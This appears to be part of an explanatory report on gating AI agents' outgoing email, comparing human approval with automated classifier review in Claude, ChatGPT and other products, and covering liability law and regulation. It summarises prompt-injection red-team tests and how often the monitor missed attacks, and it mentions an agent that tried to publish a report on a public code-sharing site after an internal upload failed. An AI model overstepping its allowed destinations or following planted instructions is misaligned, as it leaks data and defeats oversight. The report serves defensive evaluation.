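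In August 2026 Anthropic reported further tests of Claude Code. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

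Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried each of 72 attacks ten times, hiding instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because on average 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it.

Two of Anthropic's newer rules would also suit an email reviewer. The classifier now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. It is also supposed to block some actions, such as sending secrets outside, even if the user asks for them. In one case inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

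### How current products handle email

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, quoted by 9to5Google, said that Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards a message in Gmail. The newer version makes an exception for auto mode, in which Claude can send messages without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organization requires approval. The page warns that the check can miss risky actions.

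The result also depends on the permission that the user has set for the sending tool. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a guide to its agent for office work, describes the combinations:

| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | runs | runs, usually without the automated check | runs |
| Needs approval | asks | runs unless the check flags it | runs |
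| Always ask | asks | asks | asks |
| Blocked | refuses | refuses | refuses |

In auto mode, a tool marked "Needs approval" doesn't wait for approval. A tool marked "Always allow" skips even the automated check, unless its connector marks it as destructive, as it might if the tool deletes data. A user who once clicked "Always allow" to avoid prompts may therefore have no check on outgoing email. Claude Code is stricter, because in auto mode it ignores permissions broad enough to let any code run.

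"Always ask" is the right setting for the firm, although Anthropic is still introducing it. It applies to one tool at a time, so the firm would have to set it for every connector that can send email. Choosing "Always allow" later, even on a phone, overrides it. The person's answer replaces the automated check for that tool. Running both would be better, given how many dangerous commands the testers approved and the classifier blocked.

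Anthropic's guide advises users to stay close and review Claude's work, or consider manual mode, when work involves money, important files or "messages sent as you". Its advice on email is therefore more cautious than its default.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT defaults to a middle setting, "Allow low-risk actions", under which it may ask for approval of sensitive actions or refuse them. Whether an email waits for the user therefore depends on how ChatGPT rates it. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a setting that would suit the firm better. "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read app data without prompting the employee but requires it to ask before it changes anything.

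In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, a reporter describes sending an email through ChatGPT in June 2026. He could open the exact text before he clicked Allow. But an approval prompt helps only if someone is there to see it, and OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that a new Gmail message or Slack post can now start a task by itself, possibly at night.

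The same reporter got a reply from Google's Gemini that it could only help draft emails, not send them. A chatbot's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, and Google may have added the feature since. Microsoft's planned approval step for Copilot Studio includes an option to approve a whole session, which is too broad for outbound messages. Mistral AI's assistant requests approval before it sends an email, but it too offers "Always allow".

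### Better attention or better knowledge

Anthropic's main argument for automated review is that human reviewers get tired, unlike the classifier. The evidence for this is fairly good, at least for computer commands. But Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and says it can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

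Wang and colleagues consider people indispensable and point out that even a perfect model couldn't infer facts that only the user knows. Planted text that misleads an agent may also mislead the model reviewing that agent. Auto mode reduces this risk by hiding tool results from the classifier, but this leaves the classifier with even fewer facts.

They also argue from practice that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 products trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That was already doubtful, because Claude Code was one of the 21 and Anthropic had described its auto mode in March. Even a correct count would show only what companies chose to build, not how well it works.

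The disagreement shrinks when one considers what a reviewer needs to know about a particular message. A model can read an attachment and find a password in it as well on the 400th message as on the first. But whether to refund a loyal customer whose parcel broke after the return period ended depends on what the firm wants, which a reviewer can't learn by reading the email more closely.

The firm can therefore let the automated reviewer read every message and hold any that the policy would send, but not release any that the policy holds. A mistaken flag then takes 90 seconds of the employee's time, and if the reviewer misses a dangerous message, the firm is no worse off than it would be without the reviewer.

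An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, built something similar for coding before auto mode existed. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, his prototype sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person in Slack. The model could release actions without a person's approval, so it had more power than the firm's reviewer would have.

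### Who answers for the message

If the agent promises Ms Marsh £850, the firm can't count on blaming the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

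British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case concerned a chatbot on the company's own site, not an agent that writes emails, but it is hard to see why a promise emailed from the firm's own address should bind it less. Human approval would have given someone at the airline a chance to correct the answer before the customer saw it, though the airline would still have had to pay if the wrong answer had gone out.

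Few general rules require human approval in advance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article requires a person to confirm each result before anyone acts on it only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces.

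An agent that handles an order mailbox probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants and writes the rejections would. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary but addresses the firm's problem more directly. It recommends that organizations limit what an agent can reach, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones, and check that this oversight keeps working. In the United States, the standards agency NIST asked for comments on agent security early in 2026 and started an initiative on standards for agents. Its work on how to identify agents and authorize their access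 is more relevant to the credential broker than to deciding which messages to hold.

American brokerage firms face a much stricter rule. Under Rule 2210 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, a qualified supervisor must generally approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. An automated reviewer can't take that supervisor's place. A retail communication is one that reaches more than 25 retail investors within any 30 days. The firm must also supervise messages to smaller groups, but it doesn't have to approve each one beforehand. An agent that sent the same pitch to one new retail client a day would cross the threshold on the 26th day, and a gate that checked each email separately would miss this.
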